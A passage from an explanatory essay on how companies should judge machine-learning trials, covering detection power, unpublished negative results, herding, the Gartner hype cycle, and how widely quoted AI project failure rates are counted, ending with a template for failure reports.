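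Most of these projects involved assistants and automated workflows rather than predictive models, so the scores don't apply directly to the choice between boosted trees and a transformer. But the main cause of failure probably applies. On the 20 original projects, the three leading models scored 0.28 points lower on average when nobody told them the rules and constraints. A company can supply these in advance by writing down the decision, the metric and the information available at prediction time, as it should for any fair test. It should also compare the agent's system with the existing one before switching.

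An agent's price is a poor guide to its quality. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.24 per project and scored 0.37, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $1.54 and scored 0.19. Both cost far less than a day of an analyst's time, so a company would save little by choosing a cheaper agent and has good reason to pay someone to check the agent's work.

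## Failed trials and the hype cycle

A company that runs every trial worth its cost will see many fail. The $60,000 transformer trial was worth running even though it had only a 20% chance of success. How much a company should learn from a failure depends on how likely the trial was to detect a real improvement. A company that relies on other people's results also has to allow for unreported failures.

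### How much one failure should change a belief

Suppose a lender thinks there is a 30% chance that a transformer would predict defaults noticeably better than its boosted trees. Its trial would detect a real improvement 80% of the time, and would wrongly show one 5% of the time. If 1,000 lenders were in this position, the transformer would suit 300 of them, and 60 of those would get a negative result anyway. It would not suit the other 700, and 665 of those would correctly get a negative result. So after a failed trial,

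chance that the transformer suits the problem = 60 / (60 + 665) ≈ 8%

If the trial would have caught only 30% of real improvements, 210 of the 300 lenders would miss a good model, and the chance that a model is good despite failing its trial would be 210 / (210 + 665), or 24%. The failure would therefore leave a lender's estimate nearly unchanged. About five independent failures of the weak trial would lower the estimate as much as one failure of the strong trial. Repeated trials are rarely independent, though, because one bug in the team's code can invalidate them all.

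Trials are weak when they have few test cases, too little training or poor tuning, or when the real gain is close to the pass mark. The phone company wanted TabPFN to find at least 15 more leavers a month than the boosted trees. With three months of test data, TabPFN would pass only half the time if its true gain were exactly 15, and about 87% of the time if it were 20. A claim that a trial "catches 80% of real gains" therefore means little unless it gives the size of the gain.

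A failed trial is also evidence mainly against the version that was tried, as the later success of pretrained transformers on tables and in forecasting showed. If a lender trains a transformer on its own loans and it fails, the lender should be much more doubtful about training another on the same loans, but only somewhat more doubtful about using a pretrained one.

### The results that nobody publishes

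Now suppose that 20 teams independently test a useless method, each with a 5% chance of a false success. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If only successful teams publish, readers will probably see one success and no failures. A reader might start out giving the method a 30% chance of working. If the reader knows that only one team ran the strong trial, a success should raise that estimate to 87%. If 20 teams ran it and the reader hears only that at least one succeeded, the estimate should rise to about 40%. The full record of one success and 19 failures would all but rule the method out, because a method that worked would have succeeded in about 16 of the 20 trials.

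McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for such gaps in research on fluids. Engineers use numerical methods to solve the equations that describe how air or water flows, and many researchers have trained neural networks to solve them faster. McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed of the two approaches. The network was faster in 76 of them and slower in four.

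McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 articles reporting that a network beat a numerical method (79%) had used a weak baseline. One common mistake was to compare a fast, rough network with a slow, very accurate numerical method. Numerical methods also run faster when the user accepts a rougher answer, so comparing a single method at two levels of accuracy could also show a large speedup. The other was to choose an inefficient numerical method. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the baseline won seven. In one of the other three, a widely cited network was still faster, but by a factor of 7 instead of up to 1,000.

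The study also estimated how often researchers leave out negative results, using a random sample of articles from the wider field. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones. The study then examined 60 articles about a type of network that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Only 8% of these compared speeds in the abstract, against 80% of the 76 articles that reported beating standard methods.

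That last contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 76 articles had to contain a speed comparison to be included and the 60 did not. Still, 53 of the 60 articles about the slower networks gave no speed comparison anywhere. McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that they have evidence of biased reporting but no proof, and that their review covers only fluids and related subjects.

Errors can also raise the chance of a false success well above 5%. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in a total of 329 papers. Leakage means that a model gets information during development that it wouldn't have in real use. They then re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed far better than logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. Every paper that claimed this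 advantage had a leak, and without the leaks the complex models did not do substantially better. If leakage raised the lender's false-success rate from 5% to 20%, success in even a strong trial would justify a belief of only 63%.

Even a careful reviewer couldn't have caught the civil-war errors without the code and data, because none of them was visible in the papers. Reviewers also have less time for each paper. Ellington and colleagues note that submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026.

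Some journals try to solve the problem with registered reports. Reviewers assess the research plan before the experiment, and the journal promises to publish the result whatever it is. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, which could explain some of the difference. McGreivy and Hakim want machine learning journals and conferences to offer registered reports too. Researchers in the field have also run workshops for negative results since 2020, including one called *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*.

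A company can adopt the idea with little effort by entering every trial in a shared log on the day it starts. A missing result is then easy to notice, and a manager who hears about a success can check how many attempts came before it.

### Why companies copy one another

Companies seldom see their rivals' test results, but they often know which models their rivals have adopted. This can lead a whole industry into the same mistake, even if every company reasons well (Banerjee, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, 1992; Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, 1992).

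Suppose 20 banks decide one after another whether to adopt a transformer that is in fact useless. At the start, they all think it equally likely to be good or useless. Each bank runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time, and sees the earlier banks' decisions but not their test results.

1. The first bank follows its own test.
2. The second bank adopts if its test was positive and the first bank adopted. If its test disagrees with the first bank's decision, it has no reason to prefer either choice and tosses a coin.
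3. If both banks adopted, the third bank should adopt even if its own test was negative, because the two adoptions together are stronger evidence than one test.
4. The fourth bank learns nothing from the third, which would have adopted in any case. It therefore faces the same choice and also adopts, as do all the banks after it.

If the first two banks make different choices, their decisions cancel out and the third bank is in the same position as the first. Overall, the banks herd into the useless model about 25% of the time. If they had pooled their 20 tests and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 3% of the time. Most of the test results stay private because the later banks have no reason to act on their own.

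In Banerjee's example, 100 diners choose in turn between two restaurants, and all initially think A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Then 99 of them receive a private hint that B is better, but the one who chooses first has a hint in favour of A. The second diner sees this choice, which cancels their own hint for B, and goes to A because of its slight initial advantage. Everyone else follows, and B stays empty.

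Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise that such a herd is fragile because it depends on very little evidence. If the first two banks adopted the general-purpose model and another organisation then published a failed trial of the strong kind described earlier, the remaining banks would go back to following their own tests.

Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another when they adopt AI. In Orgvue's *92% of organizations have invested in AI* (2026), 57% of surveyed business leaders said they had deployed AI because their competitors had. But this could also be ordinary competition. A shop may need a chatbot because customers expect one, whether or not its owner thinks chatbots are useful. Copying is harder to defend for a model customers don't see, such as one for credit scoring, because they can't tell whether it is a transformer.

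A published failure would often be worth more to rivals than to the company that paid for the trial. For example, 20 similar companies might each be considering the $60,000 trial, with a 20% chance of bringing in $500,000. If one runs it and fails, and the trial would have caught 80% of real gains, the chance for the others falls to about 5%, and a trial would lose them $35,000 each on average. Publishing the failure could therefore save the other 19 companies $665,000 in total. The company that publishes gets none of these savings, has to spend time writing the report, and helps its competitors. An industry association could solve the problem by paying for one good trial and sharing the result, provided its members' data are similar enough.

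### Gartner's hype cycle

The consultancy Gartner has drawn its hype cycle since 1995. It is a curve of expectations over time, in five phases:

1. An innovation trigger, such as a breakthrough or a striking demonstration, attracts attention.
2. Expectations climb to a peak as the press reports early successes.
3. They fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when projects disappoint.
4. They rise again, more slowly, as users learn what the technology is good for.
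5. They level off on a plateau when the technology is in wide and productive use.

Selective reporting and copying could explain the first half of this curve, because successes reach the public first, companies imitate one another, and failures become known later. That explanation does not imply that expectations will recover.

Studies comparing real technologies with the curve found mixed support for it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, studied internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. All three went through a period of hype, but their peaks and later disappointments had different shapes.

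Mullany (2016), an investor, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved through the phases roughly as the hype cycle predicts. In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the full cycle. Many spread without falling into a trough, and about six in ten of those that did fall into one never recovered.

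These tests are rough, partly because Gartner's vertical axis has no unit. A researcher has to choose a stand-in for expectations, such as the number of news stories, and another choice might give a different curve. The curve also probably seems more reliable than it is, because people remember technologies that recovered, such as the internet, and forget those that didn't. The history of transformers in forecasting looks like a hype cycle in hindsight, but in 2022, when one-layer models were beating them, nobody could have known from the curve that they would recover. A manager should therefore not use a model's position on the curve to decide whether to buy it.

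### What the failure rates count

Widely quoted failure rates for AI projects vary enormously, mainly because they count different things, so they are hard to use as an estimate of a new model's chances. Suppose a company considers 20 ideas for using AI, pilots eight, puts four into regular use, and sees a marked gain from two within six months. Its failure rate is 50% if failure means that a pilot never reached regular use, and 75% if it means that a pilot brought no marked gain. Counting all 20 ideas instead of only the pilots raises the second figure to 90%.

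The best-known figure of 2025 was that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project based on interviews with people from 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. In the report, 60% of organisations had investigated an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. As the podcast host Wiblin (2026) points out, the 5% is a share of all the organisations, most of which had never run a pilot. About a quarter of those that had run one succeeded.

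Even that quarter is very uncertain. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, about ten ran pilots and about three succeeded. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%.

The report also changes its definition of success. In one place it means reaching production, in another it means deployment with measurable targets, and beside the chart it means a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit that users or executives had remarked on. Wiblin calls this last standard extremely high, since a project that broke even would fail it. But it could also be too generous, because it depends on the impressions of users or executives. Wiblin adds that all four contributors were developing or selling AI agent systems, the kind of product the report recommends.

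The figure spread before most people could check it. Estrada (2025), who first brought it to a wide audience in Fortune magazine, wrote that it was based on 150 interviews, nearly three times the number in the report. Investors took it as a judgment on AI as a whole and sold shares, although Fortune (2025) noted a few days later that the research didn't quite show that.

An older figure, from 2024, is that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other IT projects. People usually attribute it to RAND, an American research institute, whose researchers cited the figure but didn't measure it. According to the passages quoted in *AI Apocalypse*, they wrote that the rate was that high "by some estimates", and their own work consisted of interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, which can't establish how often they do.

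Similar failure rates have circulated for years. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* suggests that the claim that 85% of AI projects fail may come from misreading a 2018 Gartner forecast that 85% would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias. *What Went Wrong with Data Lakes?* (2026) cites an 85% failure rate for "big data" projects in 2017.

The comparison with other IT projects is no more reliable, because it depends on what counts as failure. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025) recounts a 1994 survey in which 16% of software projects succeeded, 31% failed outright, and 53% were late, over budget or incomplete. The 80% failure rate claimed for AI projects is more than twice the share of software projects that failed outright, but slightly lower than the 84% that fell short of full success.

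Surveys from 2026 have larger samples, but journalists can still misread them. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders, and 25% said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. The News International reported this under the headline *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026), but the 25% is a share of leaders, not of pilots. It would have been zero even if every organisation had moved 39% of its experiments into production.

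Other recent figures count organisations rather than projects:

- In November, Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. A firm that dropped one project out of 50 could be among them.
- In October, Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, reported that only 3% said they had met their goals for productivity and savings. That depends on how ambitious the goals were.
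- Gartner also found that 22% had extended AI successfully across several business units or put AI first in everything they do. It had 1,303 respondents, according to Kitson (2026), in *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully*. A bank with one excellent fraud model would not qualify.
- Orgvue, which sells planning software, found that 35% had seen AI projects fail and another 43% had projects stuck at the pilot stage.

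A project in limited use may still be useful. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) discusses another survey in which many projects had not spread beyond a limited deployment, but respondents thought most of them were delivering value.

None of these surveys compares architectures. A bank that succeeds with LightGBM and one that succeeds after replacing it with a transformer both count as AI successes. If a company tests TabPFN properly, finds that its existing boosted trees work just as well and keeps them, a survey may record a failed pilot, even though the company made the right decision.

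Projects also fail mostly for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) notes that only one of RAND's five root causes of failure, attempting something beyond the current state of the art, is a purely technical limitation. The others are poor leadership, poor data, enthusiasm for new technology and too little investment in the systems needed to run a model. Of RAND's industry interviewees, 84% named leadership as the main cause. A badly chosen goal would ruin a project using boosted trees as easily as one using a general-purpose model.

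The surveys suggest that the earlier calculation overstated the value of a trial, because it assumed that a company would use any model that proved better. If organisational problems stop half of the good models from reaching regular use, the transformer with a 20% chance of working has only a 10% chance of bringing in $500,000, and the $60,000 trial loses $10,000 on average instead of gaining $40,000. A company can estimate how often its good models reach regular use much better from its own past projects than from a survey.

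### Waste or the price of discovery

RAND's researchers treat many failures as avoidable waste. They wrote that chasing the latest advances in AI for their own sake was one of the most common reasons for failure, and that many engineers prefer new technology even when something simpler would do. They advise leaders to commit a team to one problem for at least a year, but the team can change architectures during that time. For example, a team that works on loan defaults can drop a transformer after a week and go back to improving its input columns.

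Jeff Bezos took the opposite view in a 2016 letter to Amazon's shareholders, arguing that failure and invention can't be separated because something sure to work isn't an experiment. A bet with a 10% chance of paying back a hundred times the stake is worth taking every time, even though it loses nine times out of ten.

The arithmetic supports Bezos as long as each failure is cheap and the possible gain is large. In the earlier example of 100 projects that each began with a $5,000 pilot, 84 ended without a new model. That 84% failure rate is as alarming as any in the surveys, yet the company gained an average of $60,600 per project. A low failure rate could even be a bad sign, because the company may be trying only what it already knows will work.

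But this defence applies only to trials that could have succeeded and that the company learns from when they fail. It doesn't cover a project with no agreed goal, a trial too weak to detect the expected gain, or a repeat of an experiment another department ran last year. Those failures cost as much as useful ones, and a company can prevent most of them by keeping better records.

### What to put in a failure report

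A good report lets somebody who wasn't involved decide whether the failure applies to their own problem. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a similar document for published research, the model info sheet, in which researchers have to justify each step that could hide a leak. The phone company's report on TabPFN could fit on one page:

| What to record | The phone company's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and pass mark, with the date they were fixed | Choose 500 customers a month to call; switch if TabPFN finds at least 15 more leavers a month; fixed before the test |
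| Data and split | 50,000 customers, about 1,000 leavers a month; tested on the latest three months |
| Protection against leaks | Only columns known on the first of each month |
| Exact model and how it was used | TabPFN version and release date; pretrained, no fine-tuning |
| Effort on each side | Up to 100 settings and two days' work for each model |
| Result, with its uncertainty | 10 more leavers a month, plausible range 1 to 19 |
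| What the trial could detect | A true gain of 20 about 87% of the time, a true gain of 15 half the time |
| Number of attempts | One; no other models or test periods tried |
| Reason for stopping | Gain below the pass mark; no problems with speed or licence |
| When to try again | A new version that does clearly better on large tables, or a larger call team |

The uncertainty matters most in this case because the test couldn't rule out a gain large enough to justify switching. An entry that read "TabPFN failed" would lead a later reader to think it was no better than boosted trees. Another three months of data might settle the question with little extra work.

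The report on a stopped trial should include the real reason it stopped, because different reasons call for different remedies. If the model was accurate but too slow, faster hardware could make it usable. If it was accurate and fast but the retention team ignored its list, another architecture would fail in the same way. If the company lost interest before the test ended, the trial should be recorded as having no result, so that nobody later counts it as evidence against the model.
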